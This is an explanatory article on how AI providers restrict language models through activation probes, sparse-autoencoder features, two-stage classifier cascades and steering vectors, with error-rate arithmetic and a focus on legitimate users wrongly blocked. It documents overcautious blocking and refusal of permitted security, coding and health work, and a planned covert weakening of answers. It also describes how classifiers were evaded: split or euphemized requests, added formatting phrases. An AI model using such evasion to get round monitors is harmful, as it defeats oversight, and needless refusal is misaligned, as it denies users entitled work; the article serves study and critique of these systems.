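# False positives and accountability when AI providers restrict models by their internal features

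## How a model can be restricted by reading and changing its internal activity

AI providers limit what their language models will do for users, mostly to stop people from using them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of these limits work on the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a request. A provider can read those numbers to detect forbidden requests, and it can alter them to make the model perform worse. Both methods sometimes restrict people doing legitimate work.

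When a detector flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the general-access model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, as dangerous cybersecurity work, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This might happen to a security engineer who asks for help fixing a flaw in their own company's product. The flag would be a mistake by Anthropic's own rules, because its list of cyber uses puts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities under "benign use", which its detectors are not meant to block. Such mistakes still happen. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), complained that merely asking for secure code got users downgraded, and guessed that the filter was "keyword based".

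Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a detector that takes the model's internal activity as its input.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The list can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on model internals assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a meaningful concept corresponds to a direction in that space. If so, one can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. A large total suggests that the concept is present. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes such a score for one category.

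The harder problem is finding directions that mean something. Models seem to pack more concepts into the space than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly and a single entry in the list rarely stands for one idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to untangle them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. Write **x** for the activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each entry *i* in a large dictionary of features:

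$$f_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Each feature has its own list of weights, **e**, and its own offset, *a*. Taking the maximum replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature stays off unless its sum comes out positive. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from whichever of the *F* features are on:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

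The SAE learns the weights **e** and **d** and the offsets *a* and **c**, and each **d** is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error for **x** plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty pushes the SAE to use few features for each token.

The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, and in each dictionary, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost entirely on references to the bridge, including pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. It also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A bridge detector that used this feature with a low threshold would therefore flag many people asking about something else.

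Templeton and colleagues also found features for security vulnerabilities that respond both to flawed code and to abstract discussion of such flaws. This breadth is a problem for a detector, because an engineer fixing a vulnerability and an intruder looking for one would presumably both activate these features. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate penetration testing and similar work differ from harmful activity in who is doing it and under what authorization. Activations can carry that information only to the extent that the text reveals it.

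SAEs also give an incomplete picture of the model. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. A detector does not need an SAE, because a probe can use either raw activations or SAE features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found an advantage for SAE features when the probe used each feature's peak value. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a probe on the activations and mentions no SAE.

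### Reading, changing, and two things that resemble them

Templeton and colleagues set two tests for a feature's supposed meaning. The concept should be present when the feature is active, and raising or lowering the feature's activity should change the model's behavior to match. A feature that passes both tests can be used to detect the concept or to change the model's behavior.

Detection reads a model's activations without changing them, so the user is unaffected until the provider acts on the score. Steering adds a direction to the activations during generation, which changes everything the model computes from that point on. A wrong detection has a time and a score, so the provider can log, count and disclose it. Misapplied steering may leave only a somewhat worse answer, which the user can easily mistake for the best the model can do. A provider can also combine the methods, using a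 detector to choose the requests and a steering vector to weaken the answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic originally planned to invisibly weaken answers to requests about frontier AI development, by steering or other means, but switched to a visible fallback a day after launch.

Over-refusal looks similar to the user, but it occurs when the model itself declines a harmless request because of how its developer trained it, without a separate detector. Anthropic measures the two separately. Its finding that the model "rarely over-refused" benign requests on sensitive topics comes from tests of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The engineer with the flawed product therefore can't use that result to estimate how likely a fallback is on Fable.

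Other detectors read only text. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, for example, were separate models that checked the text going into and coming out of the main model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that falls between reading text and reading internal activity. A short instruction added after Claude's reply has Claude rate the conversation and give it a priority score for human review. The method reuses the model's stored computation, but the rating is written text.

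Providers look inside the model mainly because doing so takes little extra computation. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that its original text classifiers added 23.7% to computation. A later version that read questions and answers together cut successful attacks by more than half, but raised computation by a further 50%. Activations are already available to inspect because the model computes them to produce its answer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on these activations performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the model's size, with virtually no additional computation. Because that is a modest standard of accuracy, Anthropic uses a probe to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that needs more computation.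 The combined system adds roughly 1% to computation. Anthropic also says that internal activity is harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output, and that probes catch things text classifiers miss. But when screening takes so little computation, the provider can screen every request from every user, and even a small error rate then applies to all of them.

Users can seldom tell which mechanism stopped them. Fable displays a notice when the model has switched, which distinguishes a detector's block from an ordinary refusal but doesn't show whether the probe or the text classifier caused the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the trigger may not even be in the user's message, since the checks also cover files, search results, memory and content from connected services. The cause is harder still to identify in automated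 work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in one benchmark of long tasks, Fable labeled science questions "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, with the switch recorded in a separate log and not in the response.

### From score to outside check

The steps in a restriction are, in order, a score, a threshold, the restriction itself, notice, an appeal and an outside check. A mistake in an early step can lead to a wrongful restriction that none of the later steps corrects.

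The detector first scores the engineer's request, and the provider acts if the score is above a threshold it has already chosen. Choosing that threshold is as much a policy decision as a technical one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The engineer's block may therefore be an expected result of the setting rather than a malfunction. According to the same post, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

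After a detector flags a message, the provider can block the request, weaken the answer or fall back to another model. Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. One flag can affect more than one answer, because the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original message is still in the conversation and may set off the detector again.

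Here, notice consists of a message telling the user about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Customers who build on Anthropic's API get a stop reason instead of an answer unless they have set up a fallback. To appeal, the engineer can use a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to rule on individual cases.

Anthropic has arranged some outside testing of its models' safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested those of Fable 5, and a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking those of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs was looking for harmful requests that get through. To check for the opposite error, harmless requests that get stopped, testers need a different set of requests.

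### Counting the errors

The table below sorts 100,000 hypothetical requests, of which 100 are truly prohibited. The detector's error rates come from Zhang and colleagues, whose self-assessment method flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
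| Total | 1,077 | 98,923 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a legitimate request that the detector flags, and there are 999 of them here. The false positive rate is their share of all legitimate requests, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the detector flags, 1,077 out of 100,000, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are actually prohibited, 78 out of 1,077, or about 7%. Recall is the share of prohibited requests that the detector flags, 78 out of 100, or 78%.

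Because prohibited requests are rare, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate requests can still be wrong about 93% of the requests it flags. The 1% average also hides how unevenly the errors can fall on different users. If 1,000 of the legitimate requests came from security engineers and 900 of the 999 false positives were theirs, their false positive rate would be 90%, and everyone else's would be about 0.1%.

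In practice, people confuse the false-positive rate with the flag rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" for Fable 5. The launch figure, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That is a per-session flag rate, which counts correct and incorrect flags together. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false positives or lower recall. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would point to fewer false positives, but the block count alone is not enough to confirm this.

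All of these numbers also depend on who decides what counts as legitimate. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier to decide which conversations were harmful, so their 78% measures agreement with that classifier. Anthropic defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking the engineer fixing a known flaw is a false positive. A penetration tester with a signed contract to attack a client's network would also consider a block wrongful, but Anthropic would count it as correct because it means to block penetration testing on Fable whoever asks for it.

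## How detectors turn internal activity into a decision to block

A security engineer's conversation with Fable may run to many thousands of tokens, each with its own activations. The detector reduces these to a single decision by scoring the tokens, combining the scores and comparing the result with a threshold.

### Scoring a token

For each token *t*, a linear probe computes a probability that the exchange is harmful:

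$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **x** stands for the activations at that token, **w** for a list of learned weights and *b* for a learned offset. The total *z* is called a logit and can take any value. The function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 2 about 88% and a logit of −4 about 2%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Anthropic in which **x** joins the activations of every layer into one long list. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

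The probe learns **w** and *b* from exchanges already labeled harmful or harmless. Anthropic generates such exchanges from what it calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of these exchanges and took the labels from a bigger detector, a text classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe therefore learns to reproduce the classifier's labels, so if the classifier labels a type of harmless question as harmful, the probe will tend to do the same.

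The labels also create a subtler difficulty, because each one covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about a memory bug. One goes on to a patch, the other to an attack on somebody else's server. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in the opening is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token its own weight in the training penalty:

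$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The bar over *z* marks an average over the latest 16 tokens, and the constant τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates. Almost all of the weight falls on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe is therefore penalized very little for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as innocent, but heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless one. Averaging also helps prevent false positives, because without it a single token with an extremely high score could cause an entire conversation to be flagged.

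### Combining the scores

In live use Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

The constant α sets how quickly earlier tokens lose their influence on the score. Because the detector runs while the answer is being generated, it acts the first time the score crosses the threshold. The decision therefore effectively depends on the highest score in the conversation, and no number of harmless tokens afterward can reverse it.

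Other rules are possible, and the choice among them has a large effect on who gets flagged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several at Google DeepMind, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One rule takes the plain mean over all tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted mean instead and learns from the activations which tokens deserve weight:

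$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_u}}$$

The list **v** scores each token, and the list **q** sets its weight. The Gemini version first passes the activations through a small neural network. Another rule computes attention-weighted averages over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The team trained the probes described below on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and also tested them on very long prompts. The harmless long prompts were coding questions padded with public code to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

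| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless long coding prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest ten-token attention average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

A mean dilutes a short harmful passage with a large amount of harmless code, so it misses nearly every long attack. The highest running average catches those attacks, but it also flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose the last rule for their further experiments. The percentages in the right-hand column call for some caution because they are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only about 61 conversations.

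### Choosing the threshold

A provider can set a threshold by fixing the false positive rate in advance. It scores a large set of presumably harmless conversations and picks the value that only a chosen share of the scores exceed. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Researchers who don't serve customers can accept a higher rate. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set its threshold to flag up to 5% of the harmless prompts in its validation data.

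A detector's flag rate applies only to the population on which it was measured. At the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its text classifiers did. Detectors that match on general conversation can therefore differ considerably in how often they flag a biologist's harmless requests.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security prompts. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as 25 extra points on harmless security prompts. They chose these weights because they considered it acceptable to wrongly flag an occasional security prompt, but almost never acceptable to wrongly flag everyday traffic. The data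 used to set the threshold contained no harmless security prompts, so the weight on those prompts affected only the final test score. Priorities like these can leave security engineers with most of the remaining errors.

### Raw activations or SAE features

When a probe takes SAE features as its input, there are far too many to use all of them comfortably, so one common recipe, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) follows, keeps the *k* features whose average activity differs most between harmful and harmless examples. If the probe uses each feature's peak over the text, its score is

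$$s = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i \max_t f_i(t)$$

where *K* is the set of chosen features. The attraction is that a person can look up what each feature responds to and see why a request scored high. Nobody can do that with the weights of a raw probe.

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea on bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained both kinds of classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, first on a small 18-layer model and then on Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million features. They used synthetic prompts for training and tested the classifiers on other synthetic sets and a "human" set. They also trained the SAEs on extra biology text to get finer features in that area. The team presented the work as preliminary, like a talk at a lab meeting.

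With peak values, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic prompts. On the human set, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features helped most on text unlike the training data. When the team translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, the feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier reached 0.90. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

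Features were also better for finding out what the classifiers had learned. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. In the synthetic data, such instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues added similar phrases to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers labeled almost all of them harmless. The raw classifier had learned the same accidental correlation, but its weights didn't reveal it. When the team tried to build an attack from the raw weights, they got phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which barely worked.

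Even so, they called raw activations a strong baseline and thought they might be preferable when accuracy matters most. An SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so it can rearrange the information in them but can't add any, and its imperfect reconstruction loses some. Where features did worse, the gap closed when the classifier received the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Using features also involves more choices that can go wrong. The results depended on the SAE's training text, whether the prompts carried the same speaker tags as the model's own training data, and whether the classifier used peak values or only those at the last token.

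In later comparisons, raw activations have mostly outperformed SAE features. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE probes did worse in 98% of settings across 113 tasks. In Fomin's own test, on attacks and harmful requests from data sources the probes had never seen, raw activations reached an AUC of 0.912 and SAE features reached 0.838. The two probes read different layers of the model, but this hardly explains the gap, because raw activations from the SAE's layer did about as well as those from the other layer. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), even picking a single existing coordinate, without an SAE, made a better detector than picking the best of an SAE's 1,024 features.

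Two results do favor SAE features. OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that they had an advantage when little computing power is available at the time of use. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter for personal data built with the Japanese technology group. SAE probes trained on synthetic messages performed much better on real customer messages than raw probes did. However, much of that text was Japanese, which the underlying model handles poorly, and the advantage disappeared in a comparison on English alone. The task was also different, because the probes had to mark individual words rather than judge whole messages.

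These findings can all be right, because the studies differ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that they vary in how they pool tokens, which features they choose and what they compare against. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, an apparent advantage for pooled SAE features shrank once the raw probes had attention pooling too. For a provider blocking requests mostly in English, with plenty of training examples, the evidence favors raw activations. SAE features are more useful for inspecting a detector, as Bricken's formatting example shows, and a provider could do that without putting them in the live system.

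### Two stages

A probe alone is too crude a basis for refusing requests, so Cunningham and colleagues made it the first of two stages in a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The probe scores every exchange as the answer is generated. If its score stays below a threshold, nothing further happens. If the score crosses it, the system sends the exchange to a separate text classifier, fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the question and the answer together, because attackers had learned to hide a harmful question in pieces across a codebase, or to have Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The system then combines the two logits:

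$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses if the result is too high. Anthropic ran it on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges were not flagged.

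The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a wrong escalation only uses some extra computation. If the second stage clears the exchange, the user gets the answer as usual. A miss is worse because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets pass. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks. In an earlier version, which used a small text classifier as the first stage, Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attack examples and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

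The false positive rate of the whole system is the share of legitimate exchanges that the first-stage probe escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the final score flags. If the probe escalates 5% of legitimate exchanges and the final score flags 1% of those, the system wrongly flags 0.05%. The classifier's average performance is the wrong source for the second figure, because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, and many of those will be hard for any detector.

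The second stage is also not fully independent of the first, since the probe's logit carries more than half of the weight in the final score. Suppose the probe gives the engineer's request a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of harm. The combined logit is 0.2, or just over 50%. With a final threshold at zero, the system would refuse a request that its more capable component scored as probably harmless. If the classifier gave −4 instead, the combined logit would be −0.7 and the request would pass.

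Cunningham and colleagues justify combining a probe with a text classifier by showing that the two disagree more often than two text classifiers do, so each catches things the other misses. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, which try to get around the safeguards. Those data can't show whether the two also disagree on harmless requests, where disagreement would save a user from a wrongful refusal.

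### The detectors in Fable and Gemini

Fable's cyber detector has the same structure, according to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026). A probe is followed by a trained language-model classifier, which decides whether to block "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". Anthropic gives no weights or escalation rate for this version. To train the detector, the company collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that search for ways past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, because it believed these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic describes only the harmful examples. The number and kind of harmless security sessions used in training would be more useful for judging the detector's false positives.

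Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage at launch so that it could release Fable sooner, and left improvements in precision for later.

The card for Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages but changes the term for the traffic that the probe escalates from "suspicious" to "cyber related". Anthropic doesn't say whether the probe itself changed. If the new wording is accurate, the first stage works largely as a topic filter, and almost everything a security engineer asks will reach the second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had described Anthropic's first tier as a detector of jailbreak attempts, in contrast to OpenAI's, which it described as a topic filter.

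Google DeepMind's version of the cascade handles high scores differently. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score *s*:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The language model decides only the uncertain cases between the two thresholds, about 8% of the total in one configuration. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Above the upper threshold the probe decides alone, so the language model never checks a harmless request that scores very high. Anthropic's system would have averaged in another judgment.

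### What is documented in live use

Four deployments have public descriptions that mention reading activations.

| System | What reads the activations | What follows a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Linear probe on all layers | Second classifier, then possible refusal |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for cybersecurity | Probe | Second classifier, then possible fallback |
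| Gemini, for cyberattacks | Probe | A "misuse mitigation" of unspecified kind |
| Rakuten's AI agents, for personal data | SAE probe on a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B | A filter removes the data |

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind documents using SAE features to trigger a block in live use. The nearest case is Rakuten's filter, which Goodfire calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs in a guardrail. The filter reads the activations of a small model running beside the main one and removes names and addresses without limiting what the user may ask. Cunningham and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that describes a fast classifier for determining whether content relates to biology. The passage doesn't specify whether the classifier reads text or activations.

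Fable 5's restriction on frontier AI development is less well documented than its restriction on cybersecurity. Anthropic says "classifiers" detect such work, for example building pipelines for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. It doesn't mention activations when describing these classifiers. They may well use the same two-stage design as the cyber detector, but the card describes that design only for the cyber detector.

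### Why harmless text sets off a detector

The most persistent cause of false positives is that topic and intent are correlated in the training data. Nearly every harmful cyber request is about cybersecurity, and most harmless requests are about something else, so a probe can score well in training largely by recognizing the subject. In the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads the prompt as text, flagged 14.1% of them. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem when the prompt leaves its purpose unclear.

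Some providers have responded by redefining the blocked category in terms of features a detector can identify. Fable 5.1 permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks them in compiled programs, since attackers more often lack the source. This rule probably makes the detector more predictable. But Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes examine compiled programs for innocent reasons, and, as with penetration testing, it will count some blocks on legitimate work as correct. In biology, even everyday health questions triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the topics that should now trigger far fewer fallbacks.

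Directions and features that respond to several things at once cause a different kind of error. A probe learns whatever pattern separated its training examples, and that pattern may mix the forbidden subject with tone, format or language. Bricken and colleagues describe a biology student asking a harmless question about the long-term complications of pneumonia. Their raw-activation classifier gave different verdicts depending on whether the student wrote in full sentences or texting shorthand.

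Accidents of this kind do the most damage when real traffic differs from the training data. Fomin measured the effect with 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, 105,000 examples in all. In the usual test, where the probe has seen other examples from the same datasets, it reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on that one, the AUC fell to 0.912, meaning that the probe ranked a harmless example above a harmful one in about 9% of pairs, up from 0.4%. The probe had partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from, and because several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, that was often enough to classify the prompt. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential SAE features were shortcuts of this sort, and none of the standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap between the two AUCs.

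Fomin used open models and public datasets. A provider that can train on its own traffic should do better, but Anthropic's main training data are synthetic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the classifiers could improve with examples that are closer to production traffic or that target the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Even with better training data, new kinds of work will reach the detector before anyone has labeled examples of them.

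Long sessions multiply whatever error remains. If each check of a harmless session has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false positive and the checks are independent, a session with 500 checks has a 39% chance of at least one. Real checks are far from independent, because successive ones read mostly the same text. A session on gardening may stay well below the threshold for a thousand checks, while one on network security may start just below it and cross it when the model reads a stray log file. This calculation therefore overstates the risk for most users and can understate it for a few. It still shows why a rate that seems negligible for a single exchange may be a regular nuisance for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

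Detectors can also flag work late. On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Those flags were correct, but a false positive with the same timing would interrupt the engineer after about 27 turns of legitimate work and leave the weaker model to finish the repair.

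## How steering vectors weaken a capability, and what else they change

A provider that flags the engineer's request can let the same model answer but alter its activations to make the answer worse, instead of blocking the request or passing it to an older model. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 included this option.

### Finding the vector and setting its strength

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activations **x** at token *t* with

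$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets its strength. A positive α moves the activations toward whatever **v** represents, and a negative α moves them away from it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a provider can steer one request and not the next.

The vector usually comes from pairs of contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, starts from prompts with two opposed answers, one that shows a behavior such as flattery and one that doesn't, and averages the difference between their activations **h**:

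$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+} - \mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right)$$

To weaken a skill, a provider could subtract a model's activations on incompetent answers from its activations on competent ones, then steer with the resulting vector using a negative coefficient. Whatever the two sets of answers have in common would cancel out, but the vector would also pick up any other difference between them, such as length or tone.

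Researchers choose a steering vector's layer and strength by trial and error. Raj steered seven behaviors in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj scanned every layer, tried nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer where steering had the largest effect in both directions. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so researchers can't assume that a setting that works on one model will work on another.

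Nor does the coefficient mean much on its own, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. A more useful number is the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha\,\mathbf{v} \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x}_t \rVert}$$

Raj then limited losses on three benchmarks to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and chose the coefficient within that limit that had the greatest effect on the behavior. One of the benchmarks was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A provider that wants to weaken a capability needs a similar limit on losses in the model's other capabilities.

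### Clamping a feature

With a sparse autoencoder, the provider can use a feature's direction **d** as the steering vector and needs no contrasting pairs. It can also clamp the feature, which means overwriting its activity *f* with a fixed value κ before the decoder rebuilds the activations. If the provider also adds back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, the result is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\kappa - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

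This is the steering equation with a strength that adjusts to each token. The steering vector is added at full strength where the feature is off, and not at all where the feature is already at κ. A high κ forces the concept into every token, and a κ of zero removes it.

### Always on, or only after a flag

Always-on steering changes every answer. Conditional steering waits for a detector:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{v} & \text{if the detector flags the request} \\ \mathbf{x}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

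The average harm to legitimate users is then the false positive rate multiplied by the average loss on the legitimate requests that the detector flags. With a perfect detector, the vector's side effects wouldn't matter to these users. But if the detector wrongly flags the engineer's request, even a vector that weakened only the ability to find software flaws would hurt the engineer, whose legitimate work depends on that ability.

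### Steering a small model toward refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model safer by steering it, and documented how much else steering can damage. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer.

To find features that control refusal, the researchers gave the model a single prompt asking for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. The model refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped each of these features to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most. They then tested it at two strengths on the full WildGuard set and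 on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Clamped to 12 only after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
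| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Steering also helped against attackers who work up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns, cutting their success rate from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher setting. As expected, the model also refused more harmless prompts. Its loss of knowledge and reasoning was surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmarks. The model kept answering but got more answers wrong. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other, and at the higher setting its accuracy was not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 78% to 43% on computer security questions and from 81% to 27% on high-school world history.

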